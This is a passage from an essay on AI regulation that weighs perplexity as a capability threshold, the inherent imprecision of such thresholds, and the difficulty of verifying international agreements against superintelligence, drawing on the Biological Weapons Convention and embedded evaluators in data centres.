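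OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is a more direct measure of ability than a count of operations, and it is quick to calculate. However, two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do once developers have trained them to use tools and carry out long tasks.

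Any workable threshold is therefore itself a rule of thumb. It will catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, and regulators will have to revise it as methods change. Speed limits have the same defect and still save lives, but a missed case matters more when the law is meant to prevent a single irreversible mistake.

Checking other countries is harder still. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspections. An agreement on AI might do better for as long as frontier training requires large data centres, which are easier to spot than small laboratories. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help to check what happens inside the data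 centres, but only in countries that let them in.
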